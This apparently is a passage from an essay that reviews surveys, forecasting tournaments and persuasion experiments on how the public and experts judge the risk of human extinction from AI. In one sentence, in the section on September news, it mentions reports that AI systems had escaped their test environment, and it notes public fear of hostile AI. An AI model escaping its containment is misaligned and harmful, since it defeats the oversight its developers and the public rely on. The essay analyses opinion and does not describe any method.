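The two polls don't establish whether the parties moved apart in that month, as President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". Politico grouped people by how they had voted and ABC by the party they identified with, so the groups differ. Chance could also account for much of the difference between the gaps, which were 10 and 16 points. If each poll included about 700 people from each side, the margin of error would be about five points for each gap and about seven for the difference between them.

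The evidence of change is clearer over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Surveys that limit people to a few answers can hide or even reverse party differences in concern about AI. In YouGov's survey of August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. But respondents had only three choices, and 56% of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. More Democrats also picked a pandemic, so Republicans had more choices left for AI. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI. They were also less likely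 to name climate change, which the researchers thought might fully explain the result.

In the same survey, AI risk was much less partisan than climate change, on which the parties were 44 points apart. The size of the gap also depends on which harm the pollster mentions. In the ABC poll, Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of AI increasing inequality, which the parties already dispute. An Associated Press poll quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* found that about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. But majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. If AI risk becomes partisan, people may start with the harms that already fit their party's views.

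British opinion on AI also varies somewhat with political views. Perez and Dutta (2025), writing for the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see the benefits of a range of AI applications. The questions were about present uses of AI, not extinction.

### Did the September news change people's minds?

A poll taken in a week of alarming headlines may record a passing reaction. Public First began its interviews the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, when many Americans had just heard the word "extinction" on the news. Without answers to the same question from a month earlier, nobody can tell how much the news added to the 63%.

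Quinnipiac repeated one question. In March, 55% of Americans said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. In late September the figure was 53%, so the warnings had made no measurable difference to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that views of AI were steady between spring and summer, with 39% expecting its impact on the country over the next decade to be negative and 18% expecting it to be positive.

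This is roughly how a sensible person would respond, because news that AI systems had escaped their test environment is relevant to whether people can control them but has little bearing on whether a chatbot will be useful at work. Changes in answers about *extinction* would be a better test, but the record has gaps. Concern on YouGov's question was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a similar question in late 2024. Concern among liberals has clearly risen since 2023, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it rose gradually or in a single week.

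There is even less evidence from outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain, but worry about AI's impact can include anything from its effect on exams to human extinction. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys in several countries, found that results often varied between surveys and that many people had mixed feelings.

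### Worry without action

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high.

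One explanation is the title's "don't care", and another is that many respondents don't quite believe what they told the pollster. A person who really expected everyone to die would surely rank that above petrol prices. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, which also suggests that the belief is often shallow.

But a worried person may have sensible reasons not to vote on the issue. She may expect the catastrophe in fifty years and be more concerned about paying this month's rent. She may also think no party would handle AI well. In the ABC poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to do so. Continuing to use AI is even weaker evidence that someone is unconcerned, because one person giving up a chatbot has almost no effect on whether anyone builds a dangerous system. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found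 in March that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27% in a year, though 76% trusted the information from them only some of the time or hardly ever.

In 2023, people who used AI more were more worried about it. YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. In the MarketingProfs figures, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, against 36% overall. Age, rather than knowledge of AI, may explain much of this pattern, because young people are more likely both to use AI and to say they understand it. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those over 65. Young adults were also twice as likely as the over-65s to fear that AI would end humanity. By contrast,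 the Chapman researchers found in 2026 that heavy users worried less, though about AI's harms in general rather than human extinction.

Some people act on their dislike of AI by opposing the data centres that run it. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed building one in their community. But the main reasons people gave Quinnipiac in March were electricity costs, water use and noise. Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, describes opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as two separate forms of hostility to AI. Campaigners who cite opposition to data centres as evidence that people fear extinction are including many people who object only to higher electricity costs.

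### Does a majority make it true?

The same site warned against assuming that majority opinion is "a good proxy for reality" on this question. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, said much the same about the Politico poll, arguing that the public's belief in the danger doesn't make it real. Both are right, and the point applies equally to people who see no risk, since AI would be no safer if fewer people feared extinction.

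Public opinion might still be evidence if people had reached it by weighing the arguments independently. The polls reveal little about whether they did. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, because people often believe someone who admits that his own product is dangerous. But respondents who call the risk "significant" because they believe these warnings add no independent support for the leaders' judgement.

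## Forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters compared

Researchers can check a numerical forecast once its date has passed, which they can't do with an answer like "somewhat concerned". They have sometimes asked laypeople and experts for numerical forecasts of the same events, and a few of those events have now happened.

### Forecasting COVID-19

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the UK how bad the pandemic would be by the end of 2020. Nearly all answered between 7 and 12 April, early in Britain's first lockdown. The researchers found the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or doctors, and only 19 were epidemiologists.

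The table shows each group's median forecasts. The "highly numerate" laypeople are those who scored in the top quarter on a test of handling numbers. The outcome for deaths is the official count, and the other three outcomes are estimates.

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Highly numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
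| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts came closest on every question, but all three groups expected far too few deaths. The true number was 2.5 times the experts' median and nearly four times the median for laypeople as a whole. Laypeople underestimated how far the virus would spread, but they also thought it was more than three times as deadly to each infected person in the UK as it really was, so they were not consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic.

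Being good with numbers helped, though not as much as knowing the subject. Dividing a group's median estimate of deaths by its median estimate of infections gives a death rate to compare with the one the group gave directly. This is only a rough check, because medians can conflict even when each person's answers are consistent. The highly numerate group's medians give 25,000 ÷ 800,000, or 31 deaths per 1,000 infections, close to their direct answer of 30. For laypeople as a whole, the same calculation gives 80 per 1,000, twice their direct answer. The numerate group's death rate estimates were consistent but still nearly three times too high. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the death rates simply because they had seen early estimates of them.

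Participants also gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the truth on three of the four questions, on average. The experts' ranges did so on 1.8 questions, those of highly numerate laypeople on 0.7 and those of all laypeople on 0.5. The method may explain part of the shortfall, because people gave their best guess first, which tends to pull the range towards it, and some laypeople found the instructions confusing. The researchers doubt that a better method would remove such a large gap between the groups.

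Specialists closer to the subject made the same kind of mistake. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in modelling infectious diseases forecast the number of reported US cases by 29 March. Fifteen of them gave a highest likely figure that was below the actual number, 139,061. Exponential growth bias might explain some of these low forecasts, but experts don't always guess too low. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, four of seven published "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

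Practice at forecasting may matter as much as knowledge of the subject. According to Recchia and colleagues, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, many of them amateurs, appear to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. The researchers also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts who gave more media interviews and more advice to governments tended to be more overconfident. If that is true of AI too, the experts laypeople hear most often may also be the most overconfident.

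### Forecasts on which experts had no advantage

Social scientists did worse when they tried to forecast how the pandemic would change society. For *On the accuracy, media representation, and public perception of psychological scientists' judgments of societal change* (2023), Hutcherson and colleagues asked scientists and ordinary Americans in spring 2020 whether things such as life satisfaction and political polarisation would rise or fall. The scientists' forecasts were about as accurate as guessing, and no more accurate than the laypeople's.

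In a larger study, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues had teams of social scientists forecast similar trends month by month for a year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than a sample of the public or simple statistical models. Teams did better if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, and if they relied on past data and kept their models simple.

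The experts on COVID-19 had a measured death rate and a theory of how infections spread, while social scientists had no comparable data or theory for how a lockdown would affect people's happiness. AI experts can measure how quickly AI systems improve, but not whether people will keep control of them. We should therefore expect AI experts to forecast more accurately than the public on near-term questions about AI, but we have less reason to expect this on extinction.

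### What the public expects from AI

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has been collecting regular forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that includes much-cited AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. FRI puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. The second survey had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (FRI, *Wave 2*, 2025).

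The public expected AI to advance more slowly than the experts did. The median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the median expert said 18%. On average, the public gave a 22% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while experts gave a 32% chance.

But the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would have forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen layperson about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had held the same views. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference, because members of the public who had forecast well in other studies expected no more or less progress than those who had forecast badly.

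One of these questions has nearly been answered. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, many of which might take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier. Both forecasts now look far too low, and the public's was further off.

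In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public, experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the public gave this a 35% chance, experts 62% and superforecasters 70%. The experts and superforecasters most often had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

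Many people would have expected the public to give the highest figure, based on opinion polls. In some polls, a quarter or more of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity, which would kill more than 50 people. The polls and the forecasts don't contradict each other, because the polls usually set no time limit. But people who say that AI will probably end humanity may not have thought about what would have to happen first.

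Experts and superforecasters thought that this smaller event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. But a single event would be weak evidence of who had judged the risk better. Experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and the public gave it 35%, so if it does happen by then, the evidence will favour the experts' forecast by only about 1.8 to 1.

FRI also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. The experts' answers depended on how quickly AI advances:

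| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. People who expect slow progress therefore have a reason to give a lower risk, which could explain part of the public's 35% estimate for the smaller event. That would not make the estimate right, because the public has so far underestimated progress.

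The summary gives no estimate from the public for the larger catastrophe. In the nearest comparison, an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities (2024), the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human *extinction* by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is higher than the experts' 10% for a catastrophe that most people would survive, and the 10% applies only if progress is rapid.

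The public gave a lower figure than the experts for the small disaster and a higher one for the largest. The comparison is loose, because different people answered different questions in different years, but it fits a simple explanation. Experts' estimates fall steeply as the disaster gets bigger, because a disaster that kills 50 people can happen in many more ways than one that kills everybody. Laypeople may lower their estimates much less because they are answering a vaguer question about how dangerous AI feels.

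### Do experts think AI is less risky?

Studies that use ratings instead of probabilities seem to show the opposite. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, 2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do or bring about, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person saw 15 of these, chosen at random, and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each would be and how positively they felt about it.

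The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them. The two groups roughly agreed about AI diagnosing illnesses and about criminals using AI. They disagreed more about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

This is compatible with FRI's result, because an expert can think that AI will probably cause a serious accident by 2050 and also that most uses of AI are safer than the public believes. Most of the 71 scenarios did not involve mass death, so an expert's low average rating is weak evidence of their views on extinction. The experts were also academics, who may see AI differently from people at companies or policy institutes.

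Brauner and colleagues also found that experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than laypeople did when deciding how they felt about a scenario. This is at least partly a difference in values, like those Paul Slovic described, so telling laypeople more about how often AI makes mistakes might not remove it.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is still the best-known comparison of experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. It ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 169 participants forecast 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

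Participants who commented on FRI's announcement of the results gave practical reasons why four months of discussion had changed so few minds. They had exchanged written comments with people they knew only by username. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

Selection may explain some of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He argued that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were probably unusually open to strange ideas. The 3% median, which comes from only about 30 people, may therefore not reflect what AI experts as a whole believed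 in 2022.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
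| Their score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each time, the experts had given the actual outcome a higher probability, by a factor of between two and four. All four results depended on the same burst of progress in language models, so the experts' advantage is much smaller than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would imply.

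The experts lost this lead on other subjects. For instance, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

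The public did much worse: educated members of the public, whom FRI had also surveyed, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. A score that low would be at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Yet the public's median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so a layperson can give much the same figure as an expert with far less skill.

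Two rules that anyone can follow, forecasting no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is encouraging for laypeople who want to know what AI will be able to do next year. The rules don't help them judge the risk of extinction, though, because forecasting no change always means forecasting that humanity survives.

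FRI hoped that accuracy on the nearer questions would show whose estimates of extinction to trust, but it found almost no relationship between how well participants forecast the 38 questions and how high they put the risks. One reason may be that many of the questions were about things like hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Another is that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed in 2022 about what would happen in the next few years, so the results could hardly show which group forecast better.

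### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The public's 2% estimate depended heavily on how FRI asked the question. It came from a survey of 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages and gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100.

FRI then went back to people from the same sample and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Before answering, they saw ten example probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

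To compare the two answers about AI, we can write the first as odds. Two per cent is 1 in 50, and

30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000,

so the second answer is 600,000 times lower than the first. For extinction from any cause, 5% is 1 in 20, and 15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000. Both drops are close to a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude. With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270.

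This framing effect is far bigger than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Between the two surveys, these people had learned how unlikely some unrelated events are, but nothing new about AI. Most of them probably had no number in mind. They may have wanted to say that extinction was possible but very unlikely, which people naturally express in percentages as 1% or 2%. Someone who has just read the odds for lightning and presidents would express the same thought as one in millions.

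The lower answer is not necessarily what people really think, because the examples may have pulled their answers down just as percentages had pulled them up. It is also hard to defend. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs has roughly a 1 in 660,000 chance of happening this century. If such an impact had even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from asteroids alone would be about 1 in 6.6 million, more than twice what people gave for all causes together.

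FRI changed both the answer format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. A reader of the announcement suggested testing them separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the chance of death by lightning given as 0.0003%. Another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. If the examples were responsible, the first group would give the very low answers.

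FRI had not tried the odds format on the experts or superforecasters when it announced these results in 2023. One of its employees, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If the odds format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. In 2025 FRI still listed methods for improving forecasts of low probabilities as future work. AI Impacts also asked researchers for percentages, so the same doubt applies to its medians of 5% and 10%.

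## What happens when laypeople hear the arguments

People who change their minds after hearing about AI risk may have learned something, or a good speaker may have swayed them. Researchers can tell the difference better if they present both sides, test what people know afterwards, ask for their views again weeks later, and check whether weak arguments persuade people less than strong ones. Most studies so far have done only one or two of these.

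### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

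In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report on an anonymous survey that attendees could fill in both before and after the event. The survey received 129 responses beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the two responses for 89 people, about half the audience. Few of them were students, and 82% had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject.

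For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% after it, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because moving the median up by just one range adds 20 points. The mean rose by less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and six gave a lower one.

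| How much people said they had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer, and people with different levels of familiarity started with similar estimates. Newcomers may have moved most because they had more to learn from what they heard. But they would also have known fewer replies to Soares's arguments, so a bad argument would have persuaded them more easily.

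People also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little before. Those who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares consider a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But greater confidence is weak evidence of learning, because people misled by a speaker also feel sure of themselves, and a newcomer who spends an hour on a subject that divides experts might sensibly become less confident.

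The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Agreement was so high at the start that it had little room to rise.

These people had chosen to attend an event with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Their median estimate beforehand was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker. Everyone answered straight afterwards, so the survey can't show whether the change lasted. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk. The paper acknowledges most of these limits.

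### Does the effect last?

An older experiment did have a control group and a follow-up. The blogger Scott Alexander asked each of his readers to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, about whether we live in a computer simulation, was a placebo. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), readers' concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Those who read about AI ended up more concerned than those who read the placebo, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

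The change in opinion was fairly durable for a single essay. However, only 2,347 people answered the follow-up, compared with 3,627 the first time, and those who dropped out may have changed their minds differently. One reader also suspected that people were being polite to a blogger they liked. The placebo doesn't rule this out, because those who got it could usually tell that nobody was trying to convince them about AI.

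Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. The average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating of how likely a hostile one was to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays emphasised different steps, so if people had learned from them, their ratings should have changed most on the steps their own essay covered best. Alexander found little sign of this, though small differences would have been hard to detect. He thought people who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings at every step, which seems more like a change of mood than a better understanding of the argument.

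### Hearing both sides

At a public debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) counted as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

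The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. A difference of three points could easily be due to who replied. The totals also don't show how many people changed sides. If 15% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 12% had switched the other way, the result would have been the same.

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt, a firm supporter of their side, speculated about why they did badly against LeCun and Mitchell. He thought LeCun sounded moderate next to Mitchell, who dismissed the danger as science fiction, and that everyone can follow the point that people have always feared new technology. If he is right, some of the audience were responding to the line-up of speakers rather than the arguments. One of his readers gave a better reason for changing his own mind. He had agreed with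 LeCun and Mitchell and already knew all their points, so he moved towards Bengio, who had told him something new.

AI Impacts found, almost by accident, that people respond differently to an argument about AI risk when they also see counterarguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In an early round of 40 people, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round of 500, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

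A few counterarguments reversed the result, which may be less embarrassing for humanity than one reader found it. Participants began with an average estimate of 24%, and anyone who had got that figure from films had good reason to lower it on seeing how much critics dispute. But the counterarguments came last, and nobody answered them. The reader suggested adding a reply to each one. If estimates then rose again, people might just be agreeing with the last argument they saw.

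### Can people spot a weak argument?

AI Impacts also included an argument unrelated to the danger. Participants were told it was a reason advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked ninth at raising participants' estimates of the risk but third for how compelling they found it.

Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, so the exact ranks mean little. Some readers may also have taken "compelling" to mean true or well expressed, and AI may well contribute a lot to music. Even so, a high rating for compellingness seems to be poor evidence that people understood how an argument bears on human survival.

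The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people gaining catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents came next. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. One reader noticed that most participants had started with a higher estimate, which may explain the result. Someone who starts at 11%, the median answer, has a good reason to lower her estimate after learning that experts say 5%, so the argument may have failed to alarm people because they responded to it sensibly.

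Some of the changes in participants' estimates probably didn't reflect a change of mind. Participants who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. One person called an argument fairly compelling but cut his estimate from 26% to zero.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

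*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested critics' claim that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

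In the February and June 2024 experiments, people who read about existential risks thought AI was more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in February they also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. The best evidence for the critics came in May, when these readers thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment.

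So a few headlines about extinction probably don't make readers care less about present harms. But people can rate two dangers as very serious without choosing between them, whereas newspapers have limited space and governments have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show how warnings of extinction affect funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects the general complaint that such warnings distract from present harms, but allows that a warning could distract people somewhat if it dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down present harms.

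In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) fear that AI draws worry away from climate change. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. They think people worry too much about Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, because it is charismatic. They compare this with conservation, where people care much more about the Siberian tiger than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They think climate change, like the mole-rat, lacks charisma.

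Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which provide new evidence about a danger, from extrinsic ones, which don't. A viewer of *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus devastates humanity, may worry more about fungi without having learned anything about the risk. A scientific paper showing that related fungi had begun to infect mice would give her a reason to worry. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were a reason to worry a little more about AI, but suspect that some of the increase in worry came from Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

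This distinction is useful because it is close to the difference between learning and mere persuasion. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an Oxford master's project that tested messages on 1,200 Americans. The project found that fear and the message's credibility mattered most for making the risk seem greater. A credible message may contain evidence, but fear alone is an extrinsic cause. Telling people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it than frightening them did.

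Agar and Vilaça haven't shown that people worry too much about AI, because they don't estimate how much worry it deserves. They also have no data on whether worry about AI displaces worry about the climate. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how important other social issues were, which might have helped, but the main text of their article doesn't report the answers.

Other evidence suggests that AI does not dominate the public's thinking about extinction. Britons asked in 2024 to name likely causes of human extinction were far more likely to name climate change than AI. Americans who disagree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority most often say that other problems matter more, and many of them mention climate change. For these people, climate change seems to be crowding out concern about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the rival view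 that people who worry about AI usually worry about other dangers too. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for other dangers. Still, someone who worries about several dangers may have time to act on only one.

### What citizens' panels could add

A deliberative poll gives people more time to check what they hear than an evening's debate does. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then survey them again.

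The method has already been used on AI, though the published examples here are about more immediate questions than extinction. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers compared them with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news. In 2026 the lab also ran a forum with companies on what the public thinks of AI agents.

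Learning more about AI doesn't always make people more worried. In an experiment by Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, listed in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about particular uses. This isn't evidence about existential risk, because people can reasonably welcome an algorithm that helps officials and still fear a system that nobody can control.

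Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx suggest using deliberative polls to judge other kinds of influence. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with AI models, and judged whether the models' influence was beneficial by comparing it with how opinions had moved in four earlier deliberative polls. Researchers could judge a public lecture in the same way. If newcomers raised their estimates of the risk by 12 points after a talk by Soares but by only two after a weekend of balanced discussion, the talk probably persuaded them of more than the arguments justified. The standard isn't perfect, because deliberation can also lead a group to a mistaken view.

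Some people want such panels to make decisions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans, after three months of briefings, choose the documents that set out how AI models used by the government should behave.

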